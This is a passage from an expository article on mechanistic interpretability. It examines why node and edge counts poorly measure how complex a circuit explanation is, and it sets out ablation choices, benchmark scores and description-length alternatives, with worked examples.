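# Measuring the complexity of circuit explanations beyond edge and node counts

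## What a circuit explanation is and what its complexity could mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. One of its main products is the circuit explanation. A circuit is a piece of the network that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour, such as closing a string in computer code with the right kind of quote mark. A circuit explanation identifies the circuit and describes what each part does and how the parts jointly compute the output. Researchers usually measure a circuit's size by counting its parts or the connections between them. That count may not reflect how complicated the explanation is, or how hard a person would find it to follow.

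### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

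h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in each layer. A single coordinate of the stream is a channel. Since every block contributes by addition, a researcher can pick out one contribution and ask what it did.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, and uses the softmax function to turn the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the channels, applies a nonlinear function, and writes the result back into the stream.

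### Nodes, edges and ablation

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are parts of the network, and its edges are connections along which one part influences another. Researchers choose what counts as one part. Some methods treat a whole attention head as a node, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use much smaller nodes in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to a residual channel, and each edge is one nonzero weight. Under this definition, the simplest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, already has three nodes and two edges.

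To find out which nodes matter, researchers ablate them by replacing each node's activity with a baseline and running the network again. The baseline might be zero, the node's average activity, or its activity on a different prompt, and the choice affects which circuit they find. Gao and colleagues use the average over the pretraining data. In early experiments they swapped in activity from a paired prompt, which made good scores easier to get but gave circuits they found unsatisfying. In one task, for example, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activity between them changes nothing in the nodes that carry the name, so the method misses those nodes.

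Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. One simple measure, from Barez and colleagues, is the performance that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit, divided by the original performance. They pair it with a necessity score, the share of performance lost when one ablates only the circuit. Real circuits seldom score well on every measure. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

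Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold for how faithful a circuit must be. ACDC, an automated method that tests connections one by one, removes an edge if ablating it changes the task score by less than a preset amount. Gao and colleagues instead look for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss of 0.15 on the task, which amounts to giving the right completion a probability of about 86 per cent. A stricter target would yield a larger circuit from the same network.

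### A list of parts and an account of what they do

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, split the usual circuit analysis into two stages. The first finds a minimal subgraph that drives the behaviour, and the second attaches an algorithmic interpretation to its parts. Citing earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, they describe the relation between algorithms and circuits as many-to-many, so one circuit can fit several algorithms and vice versa.

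In their own experiments, they wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and for each algorithm generated 100 transformers with different architectures and weights that all carry it out. They also cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that larger models need more components to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary", even where the interpretation stays the same. The larger model's explanation would be more complex by node count, though a reader would learn the same algorithm from either.

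The same list of circuit parts can come with no account of what they do, a partial account, or a complete one. An automated search such as ACDC returns only the list. Gao and colleagues give a partial account for the set-or-string task. They believe, from inspecting the circuit, that one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token where the code assigns its type, and that a later head uses the name to find that token and fetch the type. The circuit does not separate perfectly into parts they can interpret one at a time.

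In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) call an interpretation complete when every component has a human-understandable explanation. They note that labelling every component "a mathematical function" would meet this definition, so they also require enough detail to reconstruct what each component computes, up to a chosen error. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a related distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. A bare subgraph can be faithful only in the behavioural sense, because it doesn't describe any intermediate steps.

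### Two circuits, step by step

Two of the circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted are small enough to describe nearly in full.

**String closing.** The prompt contains a string that opens with a single or a double quote, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The opening quote shares a token with the parenthesis before it, so the model has to distinguish `("` from `('`.

At that token, one neuron in the first MLP layer, the quote detector, is positive for both single and double quotes. Another, the quote-type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In layer 10, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the final token is a constant positive number, so the match score is high exactly where the detector is active. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies the classifier's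 value to the final token, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative value favours a single one.

That is the whole mechanism, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges as drawn in the paper. It makes one simplification, treating the query as constant, which is a good but inexact approximation. Fixing the query at a constant over the entire pretraining distribution raised loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

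**Nesting depth.** Here the model must decide whether a Python list ends with `]` or `]]`, which depends on whether the list is nested.

The embedding of the open-bracket token writes to three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 sums these into one value channel, which acts as an open-bracket detector. This head has a query close to zero and constant keys, so all its match scores come out equal and each of the n tokens so far gets the weight 1/n. Its output is then the plain average

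(v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n) / n

of the detector's values. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector is 1 on an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1. The head writes this average to a residual channel that the authors label list depth.

A head in layer 4 turns the graded number into a yes or no. It takes list depth as its query and has an attention sink, which is a learned extra term in the softmax that absorbs weight when nothing matches well. If s is the sink's score and z_i is the match score for token i, the weight left over for actual tokens is

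Σ exp(z_i) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(z_i))

In a flat list, the scores fall far below s, nearly all the attention goes to the sink, and the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, the scores rise well above s, and the head writes a positive signal that makes the model output `]]`.

The "depth" channel therefore holds the density of open brackets, so one bracket in 10 tokens gives the same value, 0.1, as two in 20. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail in two cases, and it did. When a code comment with unmatched open brackets comes before a flat list, the model closes the list with two brackets. When a nested list is long enough, the average falls and the model closes the list with only one. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results are fairly strong evidence for the explanation, since a list of the circuit's nodes would not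 have suggested either test.

The bracket circuit as drawn (7 nodes and 4 edges) is simpler than the circuit in the network. An attention block in layer 3 writes a closely correlated signal to the same depth channel, and the team removed it by hand and scaled up the layer 2 signal to compensate. To check this simplification, they replaced the layer 3 signal with a linear function of the layer 2 signal, which raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it outright. They also warn that combining nodes this way can hide cases where one unit serves several unrelated purposes. They are "confident" about the string circuit but only "reasonably confident" about this one.

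### Four things called complexity

"Complexity" can mean at least four things here, and they come apart.

The model's complexity depends on its parameters, layers and connections. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers know every weight of a network and can compute every activation exactly, yet still do not understand the system. A huge model may also handle a particular task in a very simple way.

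The complexity of the explanation is how many parts, steps and exceptions the account itself has, and how long it takes to state. This gets little attention in current evaluation practice. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging interpretability results (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability), but none of the metrics they define measures the complexity of an explanation. They come closest in their advice on circuits, where they mention the trade-off between sparsity and variance explained. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi reviewed four families of methods and listed simplicity among the virtues those methods often neglect.

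The computational difficulty of finding a circuit is another kind of complexity. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied it for multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as units. In their basic problem, one is given a network M, an input x and a number u, and must find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as M on x. They prove the problem NP-complete, which means that a proposed circuit is easy to check but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in reasonable time on every network. If the circuit has to match M on all possible inputs, the problem moves up to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, where even checking a candidate looks hard. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and finding even a nearly smallest circuit is hard under all five kinds of approximation they considered.

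A weaker target, the quasi-minimal circuit, can be found in polynomial time. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it, though the other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that methods like ACDC, which delete one component at a time, in effect find quasi-minimal circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that a circuit need not be the smallest even when nothing more can be removed from it. Suppose that neurons A, B and C together suffice for a behaviour, and that D and E together also suffice. A search that reaches the first set may be unable to remove any of its neurons, and will then never find the smaller set.

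These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results are also relevant to neuron-level searches in transformers, because transformers contain MLPs. In practice, the size of a published circuit is an upper bound on the size of the smallest one.

An explanation can take a lot of compute to find and still be simple. Gao and colleagues ran 256 separate pruning jobs to prune a model for a single task, yet the string-closing mechanism found by this kind of search can be described in a paragraph.

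Finally, complexity could mean the effort an explanation demands of a reader, measured by how long it takes to understand and how well the reader can then predict what the model will do. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted, but that includes time spent discovering the explanation as well as understanding it. Effort also varies between readers. Gauderis and colleagues state that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and computational capacities.

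A complexity measure for circuit explanations has to measure a property of the explanation itself. The main reason to want one, though, is the hope that it indicates how much effort a reader needs to understand the explanation, and that link needs evidence. Shorter explanations are not always clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original but no easier to understand.

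### What to want from a measure

A good measure should not change when someone redraws the same computation, because otherwise it partly measures the drawing. For example, one can count an attention head as a single node or as dozens of channels, and one can treat the duplicate bracket signal in layer 3 as a separate part or fold it into layer 2. Gauderis and colleagues note that one can also flatten a computation that spans several layers or spread it over more of them, which makes the depth of the architecture an implementation choice.

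The measure should also be computable, ideally without a panel of people for each circuit. Any measure that minimizes over all possible circuits or descriptions may be impractical to compute, because it involves a search of the kind that Adolfi and colleagues show to be hard.

A complexity measure should also predict how much difficulty readers have with an explanation. Gao and colleagues concede that circuit size "is only a proxy for interpretability" and that compactness does not fully capture what people mean by interpretability.

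One measure may not be able to do all of this. Readers work from a particular drawing, and a bad drawing of a simple computation is harder to follow, so a score that ignores the drawing will miss some of the difficulty. One could score each computation by its clearest drawing, but having to find that drawing brings back the problem of computability. Comparisons also need a fixed standard of faithfulness, since any explanation gets simpler if it is allowed to be wrong more often. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a minimum level of faithfulness first and then look for the least complex explanation that meets it.

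## Why counting edges and nodes misleads

Edge counts are most useful for comparing models when everything else is held fixed. Gao and colleagues ran the clearest such comparison. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue the code. In one task, the model has to continue a loop header with `in` for a `for` loop or a colon for a `while` loop. For each task and model, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss of 0.15. They then took the geometric mean of the edge counts across tasks. Halving the count on one task lowers this mean by the same proportion whichever task it is, whereas the largest circuits would dominate an ordinary average.

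Gao and colleagues used this procedure to compare a weight-sparse model with a dense model that had the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The ratio stayed roughly the same when they varied the target loss, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 0.15. When they deleted the sparse model's circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks collapsed.

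This is good evidence that the sparse model does these tasks more compactly, though the exact factor is less certain. The search keeps or deletes whole nodes, and every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. Nearly every weight in a dense model is nonzero, so ten channels that feed ten neurons add 100 edges, including any that barely matter. The same 20 nodes in a sparse model might have a dozen edges. Some of the 16-fold gap could therefore come from dense-model edges that a finer search would remove, and Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better. Circuit size also depends heavily on the search method, since a simpler method that ranks nodes by estimated importance found much larger circuits at every target loss.

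Gao and colleagues also examined three of the circuits by hand, because circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. The count is misleading when someone compares it across papers that used different conventions, or treats it as a measure of how complicated an explanation is.

### One computation, several counts

The string-closing circuit, with its two neurons and one attention head, is small enough to count in several ways.

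| Unit | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP blocks and attention heads | 4 | 3 |
| The same, with the head's key and value inputs kept apart | 4 | 4 |
| Neurons and attention channels | 6 | 5 |
| Single weights, with each residual read and write as a node | 12 | 9 |

The last row is Gao and colleagues' own count. The other rows follow from their description of the mechanism, with the token embedding and the output as one node each and the constant query left out. Even after one has picked a unit, the counts depend on other choices. In the third row, the key channel controls how much of the value reaches the final token, but no weight joins the two channels, so one could either draw an edge between them or leave it out. Gao and colleagues' method also tends to use two nodes for each pair of query and key channels, and they write that in retrospect they should have tied the two together.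 That would have lowered their node counts without changing the networks.

Node counts also depend on how token positions are treated. Gao and colleagues count a neuron once, however many tokens it acts on, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts it separately at each token position.

Arora and colleagues also found a much larger effect of the choice of unit. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". An MLP block in this model first computes a vector of neuron activations, h, and then multiplies it by a matrix to get the output m that it adds to the residual stream:

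m = W h

Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of m as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of h, and the circuits came out about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness, even though only one matrix multiplication separates the two vectors. They suggest the likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts separately on each coordinate of h, but not of m, which makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with the coordinates of h.

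The number of edges depends on how you draw the graph. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes three equivalent ways to draw a transformer.

- If every block reads from and writes to a shared residual stream, there are 20 connections.
- If every block has a direct edge from the input and from each earlier block, and the output has one from all of them, there are 66 edges.
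- If every route from input to output is drawn separately, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths.

Edge counts can depend on the software used, even for equivalent graphs. When Miller and colleagues compared their own library with the official ACDC library, the counts differed because only one included certain placeholder edges. They had to compare the proportion of edges kept instead.

Node and edge counts can also give very different impressions of circuit size for the same behaviour. In Arora and colleagues' tests on subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. When they took the top 1,000 neurons and pruned the edges between them, their best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. A paper could fairly report either number as the size of the circuit.

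### Putting different units on one scale

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is a set of standard tasks and scores for comparing interpretability methods. Some of the methods it compares select whole attention heads, and others select edges or single neurons, so *MIB* defines a weighted edge count as a common measure of circuit size.

They start by treating the inclusion of a node as the inclusion of all the edges that leave it. If the circuit has only some of a submodule's neurons, each edge that leaves the submodule counts for that fraction of an edge. The size of circuit C is then

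|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

where the sum runs over all edges (u, v) in the circuit, N_u is the set of neurons in the submodule u where the edge starts, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of possible edges turns the total into a percentage.

Take a submodule with 768 neurons, the width of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. If 77 of those neurons are in the circuit and ten edges leave the submodule, the edges count as

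10 × 77/768 ≈ 1.0

This formula makes a neuron-level circuit comparable with a circuit of whole submodules, but it treats very different circuits as equal. One edge from a fully included submodule counts as 1, and so does a circuit with a single neuron in each of 77 submodules and ten edges leaving each one. To understand the second circuit, a reader would have to learn what happens in 77 places. The formula also doesn't account for how many neurons the circuit uses in the submodule where an edge ends.

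"Neuron" here means any coordinate of a hidden vector. For an MLP block, Mueller and colleagues use the coordinates of the output vector, m in the equation above. Arora and colleagues found that circuits in those coordinates are about 100 times larger, and the weighted count doesn't correct for the choice of vector.

### Where to cut

The count can also depend heavily on the threshold. If the strongest edge in a network has an effect of 1 on the output, the second strongest 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, a threshold of 0.1 keeps 10 edges, 0.01 keeps 100 and 0.001 keeps 1,000. A second network with only 20 edges, each with an effect of 0.2, keeps all 20 at each of these thresholds. The first network therefore has the smaller circuit at 0.1, but the second has the smaller one at 0.01. Which one is simpler depends on how much of the behaviour the explanation has to cover.

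Real circuits seem to have a long tail somewhat like the first network's. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked, but each improvement required more edges.

Researchers may also prune a circuit a second time to make the published diagram easier to read. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama completes a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5 per cent of the total score of the model's top five answers. From these, they hand-picked 23 for their particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The 23 neurons therefore matter, but their count depends more on which neurons had clear descriptions than on how many the model uses. Arora and colleagues say that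 a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Ablation and scoring

A faithfulness threshold is meaningful only once researchers have decided how to measure faithfulness. In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed how much that decision matters. Their main example was the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 for sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the model has to supply the right name. They scored the circuit by its logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus that for the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity, the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

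Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially, and with the original token positions the median was well over 100 per cent.
- Replacing activity with values from another prompt, instead of an average, lowered the score.
- Ablating at all token positions, and not only at those that Wang and colleagues had specified, also lowered it.
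- The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activity.

The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 per cent. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50 + 200) / 2, or 125 per cent. In the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores, and on a few prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent.

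These differences affect the size of a circuit because researchers use faithfulness to decide when it is complete. A team might stop at a score of 87 per cent, but look for missing components that lower the score if it were well over 100 per cent.

The disagreement can remain even when researchers understand the network fully. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known exactly, because a program called Tracr had compiled it from written code. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about each token's position. Setting that edge to zero destroys the information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Replacing its activity with that from another input changes nothing, since the positions are the same in both, so the edge can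 be left out. The correct circuit therefore has one more edge when ablation sets activity to zero than when it swaps in activity from another input. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. In this example, it determines whether the behaviour to be explained includes working out positions.

Later work has mostly either held these choices constant or varied them. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues assign fixed counterfactual inputs to each example, so that every method is tested on the same inputs. Arora and colleagues repeated their comparison with different baselines and with both mean and zero ablation, and neuron activations gave the smallest circuits among the neuron bases each time. This suggests that changing the ablation can change the counts without changing the ranking.

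Stricter tests would probably produce larger circuits. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, requires, among other things, that any supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it had on the training data without harming performance. Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and their circuits do not fully pass it.

### Averaging over circuit size

Mueller and colleagues deal with the threshold by measuring faithfulness at many sizes and combining the results. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

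f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual input, N is the full network, and ∅ is the fully ablated network. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated network and 1 if it matches the full network.

Let C_k be the circuit that a search method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the network's edges. The benchmark has two scores:

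CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. If faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first tenth of the edges and then stays there, CPR is 0.95 and CMD is 0.05.

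The two scores differ when a circuit outperforms the full network, which can happen when it leaves out components that push the output away from the right answer. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size gets an excellent CPR of 1.2 but a mediocre CMD of 0.2. CPR therefore suits a researcher who wants to find the parts that help with the task, and CMD suits one who wants to account for everything the model does. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines.

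This handles the threshold problem reasonably well, though other problems remain. A favourable choice of cut-off can no longer make a method look good, and if two faithfulness curves cross, the scores reflect the curves on both sides of the crossing.

The scores barely reflect differences between circuits small enough for a person to read. Suppose one method reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 0.1 per cent of the edges, and another scores 0 until it has 1 per cent and then jumps to 1. The second method needs circuits ten times larger, but its CMD, measured at the benchmark's ten sizes, is only 0.0065 worse, and the published tables give two decimal places. Half of the range of integration covers circuits with more than half of the network's edges, which are too large to serve as explanations.

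Since k is a proportion, the scores also don't measure absolute size. One per cent of 30,000 edges is 300, and one per cent of a million is 10,000.

The conventions about units and ablation still affect the results. On the names task in GPT-2, a standard method for ranking edges had a CMD of 0.03, the version that ranks nodes had 0.38, and randomly chosen edges had 0.75. Mueller and colleagues think the node version does badly because including a node also includes all its outgoing edges, so some of the difference comes from how the benchmark counts. The edge method's CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.29 when the search used mean ablation instead of counterfactual inputs. The researchers expected this because the benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual inputs.

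Mueller and colleagues designed the CPR and CMD scores to compare search methods, not individual circuits, so they can't be used to determine which of two finished explanations is simpler.

### What a node can contain

Counting nodes gives each one the same weight, however much computation it contains. In Gao and colleagues' usual architecture, an attention head has 16 channels and the residual stream has 2,048, so the head's query, key, value and output matrices together have 4 × 16 × 2,048 = 131,072 entries. A circuit drawn at the level of heads shows all these entries as one node.

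Smaller nodes can be complicated too, because the strength of their activity may carry information, as it does in the list-depth channel of the bracket circuit. To see how common this is, Gao and colleagues forced every node in their circuits to take one of only two values and measured how much performance suffered. The results were noisy, but allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size generally reduced this loss, even though it made the circuits larger. The sparsest models were therefore the easiest to interpret by circuit size, but harder by this second measure. Gao and colleagues add that some nodes with more than two meaningful values still seemed understandable.

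Researchers can also shrink a count by combining nodes. Besides the duplicate signal in layer 3, Gao and colleagues removed the last MLP layer from the bracket circuit and rescaled another channel to compensate. To check this change, they replaced the layer's contribution with a linear function, which raised the loss by 0.000058 nats per token, compared with 0.000269 for setting it to zero. The simplification looks reasonable for this circuit, but their automatic search can't combine nodes in this way, so the counts for a circuit simplified by hand aren't comparable with those for one straight from the search.

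Using learned features as nodes creates further difficulties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will correspond to one concept. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, an SAE circuit could also include the approximation error as its own node. This node represents whatever the dictionary failed to capture, and nobody has a description of it.

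Features can also split when the dictionary grows, which could add nodes to a circuit even though the language model hasn't changed. For example, a single feature for Texan cities might become separate features for Dallas, Houston and Austin, so a circuit that covers prompts about all three would gain two nodes. The direct evidence so far goes against an effect on circuit size. Arora and colleagues compared dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 entries on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found no significant effect. However, they tested only subject-verb agreement, which may need few of the narrow features that a larger dictionary adds.

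SAE features have a reputation for giving much smaller circuits than neurons do. Arora and colleagues found that most of this gap closed when they compared SAE features with MLP activations instead of MLP outputs. The rest disappeared when they replaced integrated gradients, a standard way to estimate each node's importance, with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. Neurons and SAE features then gave circuits of similar size and faithfulness. Similar counts don't make the two equally easy to understand, because that also depends on how well someone can describe each neuron or feature.

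### The two example circuits compared

Gao and colleagues describe nesting depth as a more complex task than string closing. Yet the nesting-depth circuit, as drawn, is smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 edges compared with 12 nodes and 9 edges for string closing.

This is weaker evidence against counting than it looks, because the circuits come from different models. The nesting model applies its threshold with an attention sink. The string model has no sinks, so it might need more parts to do the same job.

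The nesting diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP layer, as Gao and colleagues report. The six channels they kept have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. The four main components of the string circuit have only 41 edges in total, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the string circuit without any task data, but they expect that to be difficult for nesting depth. With the omitted parts included, nesting depth has 65 components and string closing has 4, which is consistent with their judgement.

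## Description length in bits

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to send it to another person. Unlike edge counts, it provides a single scale for weighing a complicated node against a simple one, or a small error against an extra edge. The idea comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which dates from work by Rissanen in 1978. Any regularity in data can be used to compress it, so under MDL the best explanation is the one that compresses the data most, after counting the length of the explanation itself.

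### The two-part code

In the simplest version of MDL, a sender transmits a hypothesis H, and then whatever the receiver still needs to recover the data D exactly. The total length in bits is

L(H) + L(D given H)

and the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls this version "crude" and goes on to refine it, but the interpretability work described below builds on the crude version.

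For a circuit, H is the explanation and D is the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. An outcome to which H gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so good predictions make the second part of the description short. Suppose the string-closing circuit gives the model's choice of quote mark a probability of 86 per cent on each of 1,000 prompts. Each choice then takes about 0.22 bits, or 218 bits in total. Without an explanation, each choice would take one bit, or 1,000 bits in total. The explanation therefore shortens the total description if it takes fewer than 782 bits to state.

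DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that memorizing the answers doesn't change the total description length, because a lookup table needs no corrections but is as long as the data it replaces.

Statisticians also use codes that don't include a description of H. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes one, the prequential code, as a way to avoid some weaknesses of the two-part code. Such codes are of little use for circuit explanations, because a reader needs the explanation itself.

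### The choice of code

L(H) depends on the language the sender uses to write H. If both parties agree beforehand that the bit 1 stands for the string-closing mechanism, that mechanism has a description length of one bit.

Kolmogorov complexity partly removes this arbitrariness. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints s. A string of a million 1s has a short program ("print 1 a million times"), but a typical random string has no program much shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute K for every string, but any compressor gives an upper bound, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the original.

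K still depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If an interpreter for language B takes c bits to write in language A, then for every string s

K_A(s) ≤ K_B(s) + c

because one can always send the interpreter followed by the program in B. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar result for two-part codes whose hypotheses can express any computation. The smallest totals under any two such codes differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data.

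The constant hardly matters for a gigabyte of data, but it can decide the result for a small circuit, since an interpreter of 10,000 bits is far longer than the few hundred bits the circuit needs. Two sensible languages could therefore rank the same two circuits in opposite orders. A circuit's description length is meaningful only if researchers also publish the encoding they used.

### Two circuits in bits

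To list k edges among N possible weights, a sender can number every possible set of k edges and transmit the right number. This takes

log₂ (N choose k) bits

With an illustrative N of 100 million, listing the 9 edges of the string-closing circuit takes about 221 bits, and listing the 4 edges of the nesting-depth circuit takes about 102. Each edge takes roughly 25 bits in both circuits, so the length of the list adds little information beyond the edge count. If the receiver already knows which weights are nonzero (about one in a thousand in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues), N falls to 100,000 and the lists shrink to 131 and 62 bits.

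The sender also has to transmit the weights' values and must choose how precisely to state them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that this choice affects the balance between the two parts of the code. DeMoss and colleagues round every weight to the nearest multiple of some step size and measure how much the loss changes. Coarser steps save bits, and the best step gives the smallest total. They argue that trained weights contain a lot of random detail left over from initialization and training, which ordinary compression software preserves. By discarding detail that barely affects the loss, they compressed their networks 30 to 40 times further than the standard program bzip2. At 8 bits per weight (256 possible values), the weights add 72 bits to the first circuit's description and 32 bits to the second's.

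Then there are the errors. Gao and colleagues' simplifications raise the loss on pretraining text by 0.000026 nats per token for string closing and by about 0.00076 in total for nesting depth. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so over a million tokens the totals look like this:

| Part of the description | String closing | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|
| Which edges | 221 | 102 |
| Weight values, at 8 bits each | 72 | 32 |
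| Extra bits to encode a million tokens | 38 | 1,094 |
| Total | 331 | 1,228 |

The nesting depth circuit is simpler by edge count but almost four times as complex by this total, which fits Gao and colleagues' own view of the two tasks. The figures are rough because the circuits come from different models, the simplifications and other errors affect the totals, and the table leaves out the bits needed to state the linear functions that stand in for the omitted parts. But they show how detail that a diagram omits can add to the length of a two-part code.

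The ranking also depends on the amount of text. Below about 150,000 tokens, nesting depth has the shorter description because its errors haven't yet added many bits. Similarly, adding a tenth edge to the string circuit would add about 31 bits to the description, 23 to name the edge and 8 for its weight. To be worth including, the edge has to save 0.031 bits per token over 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000031 over a million. Researchers no longer have to choose a faithfulness threshold, but they still have to choose how much data to explain, which at least has a clear meaning.

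Description length in bits accounts for a node's contents better than an edge count does. If a circuit's nodes are whole attention heads, listing three edges out of 1,000 possible ones takes about 27 bits. But to reproduce the computation, a receiver would also need each head's 131,072 weights, which in a dense model take about a million bits at 8 bits per weight.

None of the bits counted so far encode what any part does. The labels "quote detector" and "quote-type classifier" take 280 bits at 8 bits per character, more than the list of edges. Labels are among the most useful parts of the description for a reader, but they rarely reduce the prediction errors, so a description chosen strictly by MDL would omit them.

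### Spreading the cost of a dictionary

Labels take fewer bits per explanation when many explanations share them. Suppose researchers agree on 1,024 standard roles, such as "copies the previous token", and each role takes 300 bits to define. An explanation that defines six roles from scratch takes 1,800 bits. With a shared dictionary, each role needs only a 10-bit index, so the explanation takes 60 bits. The dictionary takes 307,200 bits, but the sender transmits it only once.

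After 177 such explanations, the dictionary has saved at least as many bits as it takes to describe. Across 1,000 explanations, the average description length, including the dictionary, is 367 bits. For someone who wants to understand just one circuit, the description is shorter without the dictionary, and shortest with the six definitions alone. An explanation can therefore have a much lower description length for a specialist than for a newcomer.

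### Describing activations

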